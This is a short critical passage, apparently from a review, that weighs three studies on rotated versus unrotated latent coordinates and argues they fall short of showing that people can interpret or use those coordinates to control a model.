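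The third study is a good comparison of rotated and unrotated coordinates, but the language model did the interpreting. The study shows that a few rotated coordinates hold more of the information needed for a caption, but it doesn't show that a person could read them. In the other two studies, people judged whether words fitted a picture. A program that labels objects well could pass that test even if its coordinates mixed several concepts. None of the participants had to predict the effect of changing a coordinate, as they would need to do to control a model, or work out which coordinates had led to a decision.
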